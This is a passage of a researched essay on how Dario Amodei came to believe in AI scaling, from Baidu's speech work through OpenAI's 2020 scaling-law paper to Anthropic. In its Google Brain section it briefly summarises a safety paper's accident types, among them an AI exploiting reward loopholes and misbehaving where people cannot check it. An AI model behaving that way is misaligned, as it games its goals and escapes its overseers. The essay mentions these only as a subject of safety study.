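Amodei told Fridman, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days", and said that he and his colleagues had only an "informal sense" that more data, compute and training gave better results. This is the hardest part of his account to reconcile with the record, because the paper he co-wrote in 2015 reports a power law for data.

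Amodei may have been thinking of his first months at the laboratory. The paper came out 13 months after he joined, which left plenty of time for rough trials before the formal comparison. His description of fiddling with dials fits that period, as does the lack of any numerical rule in the 2015 conversations.

Amodei may instead have meant the sentence literally, and somebody else may have done the measuring. Diamos's story about Engel suggests this. But Amodei helped lead the project, so he would almost certainly have known about the result, and "informal sense" would be an odd description of what the whole team had by the end of 2015.

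Or he may have misremembered. He was speaking nearly ten years later, after helping to write OpenAI's much more thorough 2020 paper on scaling laws, and a curve with five points could well have seemed informal by comparison. The "very smooth trends" he described to Kantrowitz the following year sound more like something he had seen on a graph.

These explanations can overlap, and the available sources are not enough to choose between them. Neither Amodei nor Diamos has given a date for the first runs or for Engel's plot. Dated results from the laboratory's early months could show whether Amodei noticed the pattern before the team measured it.

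## From speech to language at Google Brain and OpenAI

When Amodei left Baidu, he had seen the scaling pattern in one task, speech recognition. Over the next five years, he came to believe that it held much more widely, and he helped measure it in language models.

### Leaving Baidu

According to Big Technology, the AI team's success at Baidu helped break it up. Factions inside the company fought over its technology and resources, and interference from powerful people in China eventually led many researchers to leave. Kantrowitz doesn't name a source for this account, and Ng declined to comment. Kantrowitz writes that the lab "fell apart", but it can't have done so all at once, because Diamos and his colleagues were still there to finish the 2017 study.

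Amodei probably left around September 2015, though none of the accounts of his career gives a date. While the lab was in trouble, Elon Musk invited him and other researchers to a dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, California, and OpenAI grew out of that evening. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, dates such a dinner to August 2015 on his blog. He lists Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and "a handful of others" but doesn't mention Amodei. Amodei thought about joining, had doubts about such a new organisation, and went to Google Brain instead. Big Technology says he spent ten months at Google, and he told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI around July 2016. Counting back gives September 2015. (In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, he says he was at Google Brain for a year, which is probably a rounder figure for the same period.)

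If that is right, Amodei left Baidu about three months before the Deep Speech 2 paper appeared. His colleagues could have finished the data experiment after he left, which may help explain why he remembers only an "informal sense" of the pattern.

At Google, Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah and four others. The June 2016 paper describes five kinds of accident. A system might cause damage that its goal doesn't mention, exploit a loophole in its reward, misbehave where people can't check it often enough, do something dangerous while exploring, or fail in conditions unlike those of its training. Brockman and Jie Tang announced Amodei's arrival at OpenAI in the company's *Team update August*, where they mentioned this paper and called him a lead author of Deep Speech 2.

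### From one task to many

Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he met Sutskever just before OpenAI started. One of the first things Sutskever said to him was that "the models, they just want to learn." Amodei compared this to a Zen koan. He took it to mean that the pattern in speech was no accident, and that a researcher's job was to give the models good data and enough room, and to remove obstacles.

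Sutskever's remark contains no measurement, but he had worked on AlexNet and machine translation, so Amodei was hearing much the same conclusion from someone who had reached it through different tasks. This gave Amodei reason to take the idea more seriously, though not to be sure of it.

When Wiblin asked about OpenAI's research in July 2017, Amodei described an agenda of reinforcement learning across many environments, which he said was very similar to DeepMind's. OpenAI was not yet organised around language. Amodei mostly worked on safety, in a team of two with Paul Christiano. He had also helped with Universe, a project that let AI agents play thousands of browser games using the pixels on the screen. He liked it as a safety test because researchers could train an agent on one racing game and watch how it went wrong on another. Universe turned out to be technically awkward, and OpenAI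 was already scaling it back. Amodei didn't say in the interview that larger models or text prediction would lead to general intelligence.

He later told Patel that he had watched the same pattern appear in Dota, a team video game, and in robotics. OpenAI's Dota system made its own training data by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day, according to Brockman. A robot, by contrast, has to collect its data in the physical world. Many people therefore saw robotics as a counterexample to scaling, but Amodei saw the same trend within the data they had and thought robotics showed only that data were scarce. He gave Patel no figures for either case.

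### Why language

GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, was mainly the work of Alec Radford. Radford's team trained it to predict the next word of a text, then fine-tuned it, giving it a short round of extra training on examples of a particular task. Amodei told Patel that he already held the view "abstractly", but that GPT-1 convinced him. He said a model that could predict text well was "halfway to everywhere", since a little more training could adapt it to translation or a logic test.

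He argues that good prediction requires many other abilities. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to be able to do some arithmetic. In a story, Mary might put something in a room and leave, and Chuck might take it away while she is gone. To predict what Mary will say when she returns, a model has to track what she believes as well as what is true. Amodei saw no obvious limit to what a model could learn this way.

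Moving to language also removed a practical limit on the speech work, the need for transcripts, because text already contains the next word the model must predict. At 150 words a minute, Baidu's 11,940 hours of English speech contain about 107 million words. Amodei puts GPT-1's training text at about a billion words and says developers now use trillions. In a sense, learning from unlabeled text was the unsupervised learning that Ng had planned to pursue at Baidu.

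In Patel's second interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Amodei said that the early models learned from narrow collections of text, mostly fiction in GPT-1's case, and that getting better at one kind of text didn't help much with others. Wide generalisation came with GPT-2 in 2019, after the team had gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, which was in effect a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it to do.

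Big Technology describes GPT-2 as effectively the same model as GPT-1, only bigger. But Amodei says the broader data also mattered a great deal, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of size.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei set out his general view in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in 2026 that it covered robotics, game playing and reasoning as well as language. Its main claim was that clever new methods matter much less than people think, and that only a few things matter a lot. As he remembers them, there were seven:

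1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal by reinforcement learning
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable

The first, second and fourth are close to the variables he describes adjusting at Baidu. The last two match what batch normalisation did for Deep Speech 2, although this is an inference that Amodei doesn't make himself. Anyone who had tried the deepest network without batch normalisation could have concluded that adding layers no longer helped.

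The third and fifth go beyond what he could have learned from a single task at Baidu.

The list leaves out the design of the network. Yet when Patel asked in 2023 what might make scaling stop, Amodei suggested that the architecture could be wrong. He thought "the slope would be different" with recurrent networks, the kind he had used at Baidu, because they have trouble using information from far back in a text. This view is hard to reconcile with the idea that new techniques hardly matter. The hypothesis is also quite difficult to refute, since its defenders can blame almost any failure on poor data, a bad objective or numerical problems.

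The document's date is uncertain. Amodei says he held the hypothesis in 2017, but also that he wrote the document just after GPT-1 came out, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw GPT-1's results in 2017. He could have seen early results inside OpenAI, though not long before the middle of that year, because GPT-1 is a transformer and Google researchers introduced that design in June 2017. Alternatively, he may be dating these events a year too early.

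### The law OpenAI measured

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, including Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found three power laws for the loss L, the error in predicting the next token:

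L ∝ N^(−0.076) for the number of parameters N

L ∝ D^(−0.095) for the number of training tokens D

L ∝ C^(−0.050) for compute C, with the best model size for each budget

Each law holds when nothing else is in short supply. By these exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, in data by about 20% and in compute by about 11%. The Baidu team had no law for compute. It reported much larger gains from data for speech, but used a different measure of error.

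Kaplan and colleagues also combined data and model size in one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(0.076/0.095) + D_c / D]^0.095

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the constants N_c and D_c to their results. The loss levels off if only the data grows, as it does in the formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2019. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to keep model size and data in balance.

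Two other findings contrast with the speech work. Depth had made a large difference in Deep Speech 2, but Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Amodei remembers that longer training helped at Baidu, but the 2020 paper recommends spending most of any extra compute on a larger model and stopping training well before the loss levels off.

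That last recommendation did not hold up well. Under the 2020 rule, a hundred times more compute calls for a model about 29 times larger but only 3.5 times more data. By September 2023 Amodei was giving Midha a different rule, in which both grow with the square root of compute, so the same increase calls for ten times more of each. Researchers at DeepMind had reached roughly that result in 2022. The belief in scaling survived a substantial correction to the measurements, which counts in its favor, but the correction also shows that developers couldn't tell from a straight line on a graph how best to scale their models.

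Amodei told Fridman that later work in 2020 found the same pattern in images, video and mathematics. So he had come to believe that scaling was general before he and his colleagues measured it in those areas.

### When was he convinced?

Amodei has dated his conviction in several ways. One statement comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a talk that The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) dates to 11 March 2025.

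| Interview | Period he gives | What he says happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, 2023 | 2014–2017 | He gradually formed his view of scaling |
| Amodei and Midha, 2023 | 2019 | GPT-2 gave him confidence that the trend would hold |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | 2014–2017 | He became convinced that larger models could do very broad cognitive tasks |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2025 | 2019–2020 | He and colleagues were among the first to recognise scaling laws |
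| Patel, 2026 | 2019 | He first saw "the scaling" and thought it "a 50/50 thing" |

Most of these are compatible because they concern different claims. He noticed a pattern in speech in 2014 or 2015. By about 2017 he thought it was general, and around the time of GPT-1 he decided to apply it to language. GPT-2 was then a striking example, and the 2020 paper quantified the pattern. The interviewers also asked different questions. Patel asked in 2023 how far back his views went, whereas Midha asked about the scaling experiments near the end of his time at OpenAI.

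The 2026 statement is the hardest to reconcile with his other accounts. Taken literally, "first saw" in 2019 contradicts everything he says about Baidu, so he presumably meant scaling in language models. It is harder to explain why he put the chance at 50% in 2019, since he told Fridman that he "really got conviction" by 2017, and 50% is not conviction in the ordinary sense. He may have been sure that models would keep improving but unsure how far that would take them. His 2026 answer partly supports this reading, since he was explaining his confidence that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, which he now puts at 90%.

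His statements from the years in between also show more doubt than the short versions suggest. He told Patel that in 2020 he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making language models even larger. In March 2022 he told the Future of Life Institute that enlarging them alone was unlikely to produce general intelligence. He argued that most internet writing on any subject is by amateurs, so a perfect imitation of it would not match the best experts. He added that text leaves out many physical skills, and that a model that learns to predict every word equally may give too little weight to the two or three sentences on which a whole document depends. He called scale the core ingredient but not the only one.

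He told Fridman in 2024 that he had come to expect broad abilities "if we just scale up the models". That account leaves out those other ingredients and is probably a simplification made in hindsight.

### From scaling to safety

Jack Clark, a former Bloomberg journalist who joined OpenAI at about the same time as Amodei and later co-founded Anthropic with him, told Big Technology that the two interests were connected. He said that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes AI will become as smart as a person can't help worrying about safety.

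This better explains why Amodei's concern grew than how it began. He had co-written *Concrete Problems* in 2016, before GPT-1 existed. In the 2017 interview he told Wiblin that he tried to think about what could go wrong with a system regardless of how powerful it was. His argument that a badly specified goal could cause trouble in a video game or in a general intelligence doesn't depend on scaling.

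Scaling added urgency. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group had measured its trends on models costing $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that they would hold for models costing up to $10 billion. If so, the time remaining depended partly on how much money was spent. He also told the Future of Life Institute that a particular ability can appear suddenly even while the average error falls steadily. In his example, a model with five billion parameters always fails to add three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets 70 or 80% of them right. A developer could therefore forecast the next model's loss quite accurately without knowing what the model would be able to do.

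By 2020 Amodei and his closest colleagues were calling their approach a bet on "scaling plus safety", and in December they left OpenAI to pursue it at Anthropic. According to Big Technology, some people at OpenAI saw the safety argument as a way for Amodei to gain control of the company.

### Reinforcement learning and the puzzle of human learning

Developers now usually train a language model on text first and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that this second stage shows "the same scaling" as the first. He said that a model's score in mathematics contests is log-linear in the length of training, and that Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of tasks.

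In a log-linear relationship, multiplying the training by a given factor always adds the same amount to the score. If ten times the training took a model from 40% to 55% (invented figures), the next tenfold increase would take it to 70%. This relationship differs from the power law in the 2020 paper, and it can't continue past 100%. Amodei seems to mean that improvement is regular in both cases, but he gave no exponents or data in the interview.

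Amodei's claim to have held one hypothesis since 2017 is fairly believable when it comes to reinforcement learning. That was already OpenAI's main subject when he spoke to Wiblin, so it would have been odd for the Big Blob document to omit it.

Patel replied that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. On this view, if developers have to train models in such skills one by one, they may be scaling the wrong thing. Patel attributed the objection, with some hesitation, to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton is not an obvious opponent of scale, since his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

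Amodei expects models to generalise as reinforcement learning moves from mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, just as GPT-2 generalised after training on a wide range of text. He denied that the aim was to teach every skill separately.

He conceded that there was "a genuine puzzle" about data, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees. But evolution has already shaped a person's brain, while a language model starts with random numbers, so he places the model's training somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. Once trained, a model can also learn quickly from its context, the text it is working with at the moment.

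The comparison with evolution is a plausible explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that today's methods will close it. Patel asked why companies would keep building environments for individual programs if models could soon learn on the fly. Amodei repeated that the purpose was generalisation, so the disagreement depends on whether training on some tasks improves performance on very different ones. If it does, the inefficiency may only make training more expensive. Otherwise, each new skill will need its own data, much as each new accent did in speech recognition.

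Amodei said Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He still had a little doubt about tasks without checkable answers, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.
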